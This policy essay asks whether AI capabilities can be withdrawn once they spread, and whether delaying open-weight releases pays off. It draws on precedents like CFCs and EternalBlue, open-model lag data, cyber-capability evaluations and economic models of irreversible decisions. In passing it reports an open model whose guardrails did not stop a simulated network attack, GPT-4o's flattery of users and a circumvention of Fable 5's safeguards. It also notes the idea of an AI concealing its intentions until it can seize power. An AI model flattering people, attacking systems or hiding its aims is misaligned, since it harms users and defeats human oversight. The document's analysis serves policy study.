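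Scientists can also catch cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 they found that the concentration of CFC-11, a banned gas, was falling more slowly than expected. They traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China, and emissions soon dropped again.

### Strong encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and required companies to get a licence to export it, so that its intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign messages.

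In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996. His supporters published the program's code as a printed book, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers abroad scanned it into a computer.

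American companies meanwhile sold foreign customers weakened products with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher cracked one in eight days by trying possible values on some 120 workstations. Foreign firms could sell stronger products, which online commerce needed. In January 2000 the US government allowed companies to export strong encryption to most customers after a technical review.

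The controls slowed the adoption of strong encryption in ordinary products but never took it away from the people who most wanted it. Few people now wish the controls had succeeded, because online shopping and banking depend on strong encryption, so a technology that nobody can take back may still do more good than harm.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue is a piece of code that exploits a flaw in Windows to break into computers. The American National Security Agency reportedly developed it. On 14 April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it online with other stolen tools.

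A month earlier, Microsoft had issued a patch to fix the flawed program, but many users had not installed it. Within days, attackers were using the stolen tools to install a hidden means of access called DoublePulsar. It spread from about 15,000 computers on 20 April to more than 200,000 five days later, according to mnemonic's *Threat Advisory* (2017). Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017) reports that attackers had infected more than 400,000 computers with one of the leaked tools before the best-known attack began.

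That attack was WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. It started on 12 May, 59 days after the patch and 28 days after the leak, and reached 150 countries, according to Virus Bulletin's *EternalBlue* (2018). Microsoft quickly issued emergency patches for versions of Windows it no longer supported. In June, attackers used EternalBlue again in NotPetya, another destructive program.

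Nobody took back the EternalBlue exploit, and anyone can still obtain it. It became less dangerous because the computers it worked on became rarer. This took years, and Verdict later reported that almost a million machines still used the obsolete file-sharing system that EternalBlue attacks, though some may have had the patch.

### Which features make reversal likely

Five features might explain why governments could withdraw some of these technologies but not others. The last two rows of the table apply the same features to AI.

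| Technology | Physical or copyable | Producers | Visibility of use | Substitute | Who bears the harm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's nuclear weapons | Physical | One government | Low | None needed once the threat eased | Potential targets; the owner, through isolation | Dismantled |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Physical | Few makers, many users | High, through air measurements | Other gases | Everyone | 99 percent phased out |
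| Strong encryption | Copyable | Many | Low | Only weaker encryption | Mostly police and intelligence agencies | Controls relaxed |
| EternalBlue | Copyable | One, then anyone with a copy | Attacks visible, possession hidden | Other exploits | Mostly others | Blunted by patches |
| Published AI models | Copyable | Few makers, many holders | Low on private machines | Newer or closed models, for most uses | Often others, in cases of misuse | Open |
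| Training of frontier models | Needs physical chips | Few | Fairly high, because data centres are large | None of equal ability | Uncertain | Open |

Only the first feature cleanly separates the technologies that governments withdrew from those that stayed. Users of a gas eventually run out after factories stop making it, but software is never used up, and one surviving copy is enough to restart its spread. Being physical is not enough to make a technology withdrawable, since people still make and sell heroin even though it is illegal almost everywhere.

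Having few producers makes a technology easier to take back only if users depend on them for new supplies. Refrigerator owners could not make CFCs at home, so governments could deal with the manufacturers. EternalBlue had a single maker, but after it leaked, people could copy it without the maker.

Being able to detect violations matters most when some holders of a technology want to cheat. South Africa's government wanted to give up its nuclear weapons, and it dismantled them without outside inspectors watching. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals had to bind many countries and firms with different interests, and air measurements made violations hard to hide. A good substitute for the technology makes cheating less tempting.

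Whether a technology was taken back depended more on whether its holders thought they would be better off without it than on who bore the harm. By 1990, South Africa's leaders thought this about their nuclear weapons. Governments that signed the Montreal Protocol had a similar reason to act, because ozone depletion threatened their own populations. Criminals with a copy of EternalBlue had nothing to gain by deleting it, and users of encryption wanted to keep it because it protected them.

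Four cases are too few to establish how much each feature matters, particularly since both withdrawn technologies were physical and had few makers. Even very wide use can be reversed, since CFCs were withdrawn after reaching homes all over the world. Two cases suggest that copyable technologies resist recall, and there is also a clear reason to expect this, because a recall has to reach every copy.

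Published AI models resemble encryption and EternalBlue in most respects. A safer substitute might draw away most users, as new refrigerants did, but not the malicious ones. Patching would also help less than it did against EternalBlue, which used particular flaws in one company's software. A capable model can help people find new flaws or do harm that no software update can prevent.

Training new frontier models has more in common with making CFCs. It requires specialised chips and large buildings, and few companies can do it, so governments could in principle stop or limit it. But frontier models have no substitute of equal ability, and most developers and their governments still expect to gain from building stronger ones.

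## How capabilities spread when nobody releases them

A developer that keeps its weights closed cannot stop others from training a model that does the same things. The argument against wide distribution therefore relies on a second premise, that the holders of a capability can still delay its spread for a useful time. The length of the delay depends mainly on how fast training becomes cheaper and how much new developers can copy from earlier ones.

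### Why the same capability gets cheaper to train

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computation. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of this progress. The access effect is that a given capability costs less to train, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that each actor gets a better model for the same money.

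Cheaper training lets more developers reach a given capability, and it also lets the biggest spenders build stronger models. Three imaginary developers with different budgets illustrate both effects. The biggest spender reaches a new capability first. Later the second-biggest can afford it too, but by then the biggest has a much stronger model. Cheaper training can therefore spread every capability in turn without closing the gap between rich and poor developers.

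Suppose a capability costs 100 million dollars to train today, and the cost falls by the same factor every year. The number of years until it costs 1 million dollars is the logarithm of 100 divided by the logarithm of that factor, which is about 4.2 years if the cost falls threefold a year, 2.6 if it falls sixfold and 1.7 if it falls sixteenfold. By then, a leader that still spends 100 million dollars can do training that would have cost 10 billion at the start.

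The true rate is uncertain. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, a little under threefold a year, with a range of five to fourteen months. If halving takes fourteen months, the cost of the capability in the example would take almost eight years to fall to 1 million dollars. Cheaper chips make the cost fall faster, so a sixfold fall each year is fast but believable. A sixteenfold fall is far above the range for computation alone and serves here as an extreme case.

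### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open-weight models is a more direct measure of how long a capability stays scarce. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date when the best model of any kind did not score clearly higher. On average, that date was four months earlier.

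The result depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the test results to allow for uncertainty, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. Requiring a strictly higher score would have made the average lag six months. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a range of four to eight months in late 2025, based on other organisations' data.

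Epoch AI gives two reasons why its figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. Leading companies also don't always release their best models, so the index omits some of them. In *How far behind are open models?*, the people who run the WeirdML test estimate that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. They add that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosts, some of which may run them badly.

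AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the lag in hacking ability using 70 short tasks. The tasks range from some that a technically minded beginner could solve to others that call for more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

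The researchers also tested the models in a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks, and because a model may get stuck for lack of either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. Combining both kinds of test, AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It warns that these results don't measure other capabilities, so they cannot be used to estimate the lag in biology.

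Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, compared models with ten security professionals and found that the best open models lagged the best closed ones by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The firm also found that the length of hacking tasks AI models can complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. These figures imply that the best open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed ones could.

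Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in September 2026 open models were about seven months behind closed ones at reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. It also reports that in October Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the strongest open model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

| Source | Ability | Models or period | Lag of open models |
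|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| AISI | Hacking | Open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Hacking | Models up to early 2026 | 5.7 months |
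| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The tests differ too much to show whether the lag is growing or shrinking, but all the estimates are between three and ten months. A lag this short limits how long the leading developers could slow down together before others caught up.

These figures measure how long ago closed models reached the level that open models have now, not how long open models will take to reach today's frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index of general ability, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. AISI likewise says its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April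 2026.

The lag also depends on developers' decisions. It would fall to zero the day any leading company published its best weights, so the measured lag is the time the leaders gain by all keeping their models closed.

Running a capable model also gets cheaper. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year or less. At advertised prices, one attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far, but about 70 attempts with it cost as much as one with Opus.

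### Copying, distillation and independent discovery

Reductions in the computation needed to reach a given capability do not alone explain lags this short. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one-eleventh of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-5. K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index less than six months after GPT-5's release. If the computation needed fell threefold a year, an elevenfold reduction would take more than two years, and even at sixteenfold a year it would take over ten months. Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, and OpenAI may have used more computation than it needed to reach that level. But the comparison suggests that Moonshot also gained from learning what had worked for others.

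One way to learn from another developer's model is distillation, in which a developer puts many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. Learning from worked examples saves the weaker model's developer much of the trial and error that went into the stronger one. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic's terms prohibit rivals from distilling Claude.

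In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of breaking this rule. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation to a US House committee, saying that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to collect its models' answers.

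These figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete with the companies they accuse. Outsiders cannot check the two accusers' account records, and the number of exchanges does not measure how much the Chinese models improved as a result.

If distillation works as well as the accusers fear, a company that sells access to a model is also selling rivals the material to imitate it. Limiting a model to a few vetted customers makes imitation harder but doesn't stop others from developing the same ability on their own. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI sees hacking ability increasingly emerging as a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working without supervision. A company trying to build a better programming assistant may therefore also make it better at hacking, without ever having seen the model its rival withheld.

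### How long Claude Mythos Preview was alone

Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool. It was the first model to complete all 32 steps of "The Last Ones", succeeding in three of ten attempts. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*.

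OpenAI matched the network result in less than a month. On 30 April, AISI reported that the company's GPT-5.5 had completed the same attack in two of ten attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). With so few attempts, the difference between GPT-5.5's two successes and Mythos' three is no evidence that Mythos was better. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos on a range of shorter hacking exercises.

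Mythos was no longer unique, but OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-5.5 and so could monitor its customers and block their requests. The first open-weight model to complete the attack, Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, lacked that protection. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the American government's AI testing centre, reports that Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts. Its guardrails did not stop it from attempting the attack.

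Kimi K3 was still much less reliable than the best closed models. On average it reached step 17, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Two of those models completed the whole attack, one in six of its ten attempts and the other in seven. The institutes also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The best American models turned an average of 20 of these into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while K3 turned none of them into such attacks.

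An open model therefore first succeeded about three and a half months after Mythos did, but not yet reliably. An attacker who can easily retry may need only one success in ten attempts. But on a well-guarded network, each failed attempt could expose the attacker. The simulated network did not include this risk, since it had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

Open models kept improving in the autumn. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, which the security firm Irregular said in October was the best result it had recorded for an openly available model. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* describes another test, by the evaluation firm Vals, in which a restricted OpenAI model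 achieved about 81 percent of its objectives and an open DeepSeek model 73 percent. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the models had to break into one company's network and use it to reach another's. The OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives in that scenario, and the DeepSeek model met 21.

Open models have matched some closed ones at one task, finding security flaws in software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a trial by the security firm A Security, in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws the firm had planted in web applications. None of the five closed models in the trial did as well. But A Security didn't include Anthropic's models, and it tested every model inside the firm's own hacking software, which may have suited some models better than others.

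### Whether "it will spread anyway" justifies a release

A developer may argue that publishing a capability now does no extra harm if everyone will have it within months anyway. Whether this is true depends on what people would do with those months if the developer didn't publish.

Suppose misuse of a new capability would cost society 10 million dollars a month, and six months of work on defences would cut this to 2 million. If the developer publishes at once, society loses 60 million dollars while it builds the defences. If the capability stays scarce for six months and defenders use that time to do the work, society avoids this loss. If they wait until the capability spreads before starting, society loses the same 60 million dollars, but six months later. If the delay lasted four months and defenders worked throughout it, society would avoid 40 million dollars of the loss.

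If honest users would gain $3 million a month from the capability, a six-month delay also costs them $18 million. Preparing during the delay is worth more than that in this example, but if nobody prepares, the delay would only postpone the harm and withhold the benefits.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls the time before a capability becomes widespread an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that using these buffers well is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands for good. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly recommends reducing the harm that a capability does once it has spread to a given extent. It points out that controlling who develops and obtains AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and also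 obstructs beneficial uses.

The history of nuclear weapons supports part of Toner's case. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, preventing their spread has taken a treaty, international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Even partial enforcement was possible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium or a similar material, and copying model weights requires nothing like that.

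A developer can accept that a capability will spread and still withhold it for now, because publishing early shortens the buffer before it becomes widely available. An open-weight developer can also create a short buffer. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to trusted partners and offered a service for finding flaws in software, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

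During such a period, software makers can use the new model to find and fix flaws in their own products. Other organisations can install updates faster, replace equipment that no longer receives them and practise responding to attacks. AISI describes the lag as "preparation time" for defenders, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to put basic protections in place and use AI to defend themselves.

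There is some evidence that software makers used the time after Mythos was introduced to find and disclose flaws. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a spike in newly disclosed flaws after its introduction. A social media post reproduced by Mediafax summarises a paper on 13 large American firms with early access. These firms reportedly disclosed about 120 percent more flaws than would be expected from the record of 267 Chinese technology firms without access. The increase was only about 40 percent when the researchers compared them with 26 large firms outside China. Anthropic chose the 13 firms, so they may have been unusually well placed to use the model.

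Finding a flaw does not protect users until they receive the repair. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn repairs visible in Firefox's public code into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about 1,000 dollars per attack. Software makers who use the buffer to find more flaws therefore need to get repairs to users faster, or they will give attackers more repairs to turn into attacks.

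Many users will be slow to install fixes even then, as they were before WannaCry. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that wide access to models helps defenders, because a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos calls this overstated, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both can be right, because a large software company can do a lot in four months, while a hospital may need years to replace its old equipment.

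The buffer is therefore useful against some dangers and too short for others. Where defences take years to build, as vaccines often do, a few months of scarcity help little unless the work is already under way. But defenders can begin when weaker models show signs of a dangerous ability, and the months gained by withholding the stronger model then add to a much longer period of preparation.

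## When it pays to wait before a step that cannot be undone

In the months before a capability spreads, defenders can prepare for it, and the developer that holds it can find out whether releasing it would be a mistake. The argument's third premise is that people will learn something in that time that could change the decision. Economists have studied such decisions since the 1970s, starting with decisions about forests.

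### Option value

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a separate paper by Claude Henry the same year showed that comparing expected costs and benefits is not enough when a decision is irreversible. For example, a forest owner deciding whether to clear the land for farming may know roughly what the crops would earn but not what the forest is worth, since it may contain species that nobody has studied. The owner can preserve the forest now and still clear it later, but clearing it now rules out preserving it.

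The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives numbers for this case. Keeping the forest is worth 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it turns out to be ordinary. Waiting for a while and then clearing it is worth 140 either way. An owner who waits can therefore get 320 in the first case and 140 in the second, whereas one who promised at the start to preserve the forest forever would get 320 in the first but only 60 in the second.

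Option value is what it is worth to keep a choice open until more is known. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, expresses it as the difference between two averages. For two choices with uncertain results a and b, it is

E[max(a, b)] − max(E[a], E[b])

where E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is the average result for someone who learns the truth before choosing. The second is the result for someone who must choose on averages alone. The first is never smaller, because a person who knows more can always make the same choice as before. This holds even for people who don't mind risk.

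Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their result for all-or-nothing choices, and it can fail when people choose how much of something to do. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the result holds more widely than economists had thought, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. Publishing a model's weights is close to an all-or-nothing choice, so the original result is a reasonable guide.

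Option value can be large or small, and it is zero if delay brings no information. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the cost of committing now instead of learning for another year was more than 75 percent of the total people would pay.

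### A worked example

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Publishing them gives society a benefit of 1 unit now. There is an 80 percent chance that the model will prove harmless, in which case society later gains another 4 units. If the model proves harmful, society later loses 10 units.

| Choice | Now | Later, if harmless (80%) | Later, if harmful (20%) | Expected total |
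|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 1 | 4 | −10 | 2.2 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Publish now, withdraw if harmful | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then publish | 0 | 4 | −10 | 1.2 |

Publishing now is worth 1 + 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 2.2, which is above zero, so an ordinary comparison of benefits and harms would favour it. But waiting is worth more, at 3.2. Waiting gives up the early benefit of 1 but provides information worth 2, the difference between waiting with and without learning. Publishing now and withdrawing the model if it proved harmful would be best, but nobody can withdraw published weights.

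Waiting can be the better choice even when harm is unlikely. If the probability of harm is p, waiting is better whenever 10p is greater than 1, or when p is above 10 percent. Publishing at once still has a positive expected value until p reaches about 36 percent. Between those two figures, a developer who weighs only the expected benefits of publishing against the expected harms would publish when it should wait.

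Nobody can say with confidence whether a real model falls above or below the 10 percent line. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a survey on the worst risks from AI in which the upper and lower quarters of the estimates differed by a factor of about 100.

The result also depends on how people learn whether a model is harmful. If only publication reveals the harm, a developer learns nothing about it by waiting, so waiting is worth 1.2 and publishing at once is better. If tests during the delay would expose a harmful model with probability s, waiting is worth 1.2 + 2s, so the tests must catch more than half of harmful models to justify the delay.

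A rival may build or copy the capability and publish a similar model while the first developer waits. Society then gets the later benefits and harms whatever the first developer does, and these are worth 1.2 on average. If the probability that a rival publishes is r, waiting is worth 3.2 − 2r and is the better choice only if r is below one half. If there is a 10 percent chance each month that a rival publishes, the probability that one has done so is 47 percent after six months and 52 percent after seven.

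With both weaknesses included, waiting is worth 1.2 + 2s(1 − r). Suppose tests would catch 70 percent of harmful models (s = 0.7) and the chance of a rival's release is 30 percent (r = 0.3). Either weakness alone would still favor waiting, but together they reduce its value to 2.18, slightly less than publishing at once.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a difficulty with controlling any new technology. Early on, a government can easily change how the technology develops but knows too little about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and firms depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

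*Radical Optionality*, a proposal for governing AI, describes the same problem. Governments may stifle innovation or lock in poor rules if they act early, but they may lose their chance to act if they wait. They have less time with AI than they had with earlier technologies because its abilities change within months.

The dilemma limits the option-value case for waiting. Waiting is worthwhile if people learn more while they can still choose, but they may learn only from wide use, which cannot be undone. Economists who have modelled the spread of AI disagree largely because they make different assumptions about how much can be learned before wide use.

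### If people learn as time passes

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, a discovery they call a disaster. After a disaster, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. They give the example of schools, where it may be impossible to remove language models once teaching depends on them, even if they prove to harm learning.

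People in this model learn just by watching time pass. Each year without a disaster makes them more confident that none will come. If the probability of a disaster is μ at the start, and one that is coming arrives at an average rate of λ a year, the probability after t quiet years is

μe^(−λt) / (μe^(−λt) + 1 − μ)

Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 percent probability that a disaster will ever happen, and assume that if one does, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without one, the probability falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent.

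A sector should switch to the new technology when this year's gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it. That loss is the chance of a disaster this year, times the chance that the sector cannot switch back, times all the later damage. The least dangerous sectors therefore switch first, and others follow as a disaster comes to seem less likely. In the numerical example, the last sectors switch after about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and after almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent. Adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster because a more powerful technology does more damage, and because a short delay gives up only a small part of the benefits of a long future of rapid growth.

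Two assumptions help make these delays so long. The first is that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so society gives up almost nothing by waiting in the early years. The second is that Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4 percent a year, only just above the faster rate of improvement. A permanent loss that grows at 3.8 percent then has a present value of 500 times its current yearly amount, compared with about 71 times at the slower rate. They acknowledge that the true values are very uncertain, so the useful result is the gradual path rather than the number of years.

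Firms that bear only part of the damage switch to a new technology too early. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use at rates that vary by sector, or banning its use in the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe. A ban is much easier to enforce when people use the technology through a provider than when a developer publishes the weights, because published weights let every sector obtain the model on the same day.

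### If people learn only from use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024; published in *Economic Policy* in 2025) makes the opposite assumption, that learning about AI's harms requires using it. In the model, a regulator chooses how widely people adopt AI in the first of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this equals the adoption rate, so the harm cannot be discovered if nobody uses AI.

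If adoption is reversible, wide early use can be right even for someone who expects it to do more harm than good at first. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 30 percent chance that it is harmful and also does damage of 4 per period. Using it in the first period loses 0.2 on average. But full adoption in that period shows whether the technology is harmful, and people continue only if it is not, so the second period gains 0.7 on average. If both periods count equally, the overall expected gain is 0.5.

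If adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning from use makes optimists more cautious and some pessimists more willing to allow adoption. With the same payoffs and no learning, the regulator should let everyone adopt at a 24 percent chance of harm and nobody at 26 percent. If use reveals whether the technology is harmful, the best share of adopters in the first period is about 53 percent at a 24 percent chance of harm and 47 percent at 26 percent. Some people adopt early so that the rest can learn from them, but these early adopters cannot reverse their adoption if the technology proves harmful.

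Gans points out that laboratory tests can measure AI's direct effects but may miss how people adapt to it. He also uses the example of schools, where AI may discourage students by making them harder to assess, but may over the years give them new ways to learn. A short test would find only the first effect. Acemoglu and Lensman fear that schools could not give up AI once they had adopted it, while Gans fears that nobody would know whether they should without seeing it in real use.

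Recent experience with AI models supports each side on different questions. Researchers measured hacking ability on simulated networks and studied data filtering on small models they trained for the purpose, and neither required a public release. By contrast, ordinary users noticed GPT-4o's excessive flattery after OpenAI had deployed the updated model, and Amazon's researchers found the way around Fable 5's safeguards using a model already on sale. But both models were closed, so the developers could act on what people had learned. Much learning from use therefore doesn't require an irreversible release.

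Limited trials are less reliable for learning about rare and deliberate harm. Someone planning an attack has no reason to take part in a trial or reveal the plan, and a thousand honest users might never make a request that shows how the AI could help an attacker.

*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends small experiments rather than a general pause. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a formal version in which the regulator first decides whether a developer may release an algorithm immediately or must test it in a sandbox, a restricted trial. After the trial, the regulator decides whether the developer may release the algorithm or must withdraw it. The paper finds that a tax on harm alone would not work as well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what they believe.

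### A limit on speed

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. In each period a firm can raise the level of a technology's development or deployment, or leave it unchanged, but can never lower it. The firm learns as it raises the level and also as time passes, and it may know more than the regulator. It is also more eager to go ahead than is best for society, because it bears too little of the harm or keeps too much of the gain.

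Because the regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants, Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that does best in the worst case. They prove that this rule is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator sets a ceiling on the level in each period and revises the ceiling as evidence comes in. The firm pays no tax or penalty if it stays below the ceiling.

The regulator sets the ceiling as high as it would take the technology itself, given what it knows. A firm cannot go above the ceiling, but it might choose to stay below it because it has seen bad news or wants to learn more before committing. Since the firm is more eager than society, society does at least as well when the firm chooses to hold back.

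A regulator can also be trusted to keep to this rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, every other rule with the same worst-case guarantee would eventually give the regulator a reason to change it. Their 2024 paper shows that an ordinary tax on development alone can leave society with an arbitrarily bad result when harms are rare and extreme, and that a hard limit prevents this. Each period without harm makes the firm slightly more confident, so it may continue development past the point where a regulator with the same belief would stop.

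A speed limit on deployment has to apply before a developer publishes a model's weights, because afterwards the developer no longer controls how far the model spreads.

### The missing second developer

All three models leave out a second developer whom the regulator cannot control. Acemoglu and Lensman let firms in different sectors decide when to adopt, but the technology improves at a fixed rate and nobody competes to build it. In Gans's model, a single regulator sets the rate of adoption for everyone. Koh and Sanguanmoo model one firm and one regulator, and leave open who should set the limits and how anyone would enforce them.

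This omission matters more for AI than it would for a forest, which usually has one owner. In the worked example, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance that a rival releases during the delay is below 50%. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by three to ten months, so a leading developer acting alone may have only that long to wait. It could not follow a path that takes 40 years. A government can make firms under its authority wait longer, but not foreign ones.

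The models are more useful for a group of developers or states that could act together. They give such a group a reason to proceed gradually, even if its members don't mind risk and expect the technology to be good on balance. None of the models covers whether the members would keep to a common limit.

### Irreversible costs of delay

One objection to waiting is that delay also causes permanent losses. If a model would help find a treatment, patients who die before its release cannot benefit from it. The OECD describes a similar difficulty with climate change. Governments could postpone spending on emission cuts until the science improves, but the earth warms in the meantime, and some of the damage is permanent. Because the spending and the warming are both irreversible, the aim of keeping options open does not by itself favour acting or waiting.

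In the worked example, publishing at once would be better than waiting if publication brought an early benefit of more than 2 instead of 1. It would also be better if delay permanently cut the later benefit from 4 to less than 2.75, perhaps because an opportunity had passed. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* raises both possibilities and describes reversibility as a matter of degree.

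Releasing a model's weights early usually adds less benefit than it seems to, because a developer who withholds them can still sell access to the model. Waiting delays only the uses that require the weights, such as studying the model's workings or using it on private data without sending the data to a company. These uses matter, but they are only part of a new model's value. A decision to wait is also easier to correct than a release, since the developer can publish the weights the next day, unless a company uses the delay to make itself impossible to challenge.

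Past calls for delay can also look mistaken in hindsight. In 2023 an open letter asked developers to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that this request now seemed premature, because stronger systems had done no significant harm and developers had learned a great deal by building them. The outcome is some evidence that the danger was smaller than the signatories feared, but it is weak evidence against caution in general. In the worked example, waiting is the better choice even though four out of five releases turn out well.

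### Waiting for a first disaster

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Scott Alexander makes a political argument against early restrictions. He argues that societies hate to prepare for disasters but react strongly after one happens, as they did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He concludes that campaigners should demand early action only where a first, limited disaster would come too late to serve as a warning. He does not think open-weight models meet this condition when the danger is people misusing them.

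If criminals use these models for hacking, he expects billions of dollars in damage and then a ban, long before the internet collapses. Biological attacks worry him more, although the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of such attacks by non-state groups is zero. AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so he expects a small attack to alarm governments before a huge one is possible. He makes an exception for an AI system that might seize power, since a clever one would hide its intentions until it was ready.

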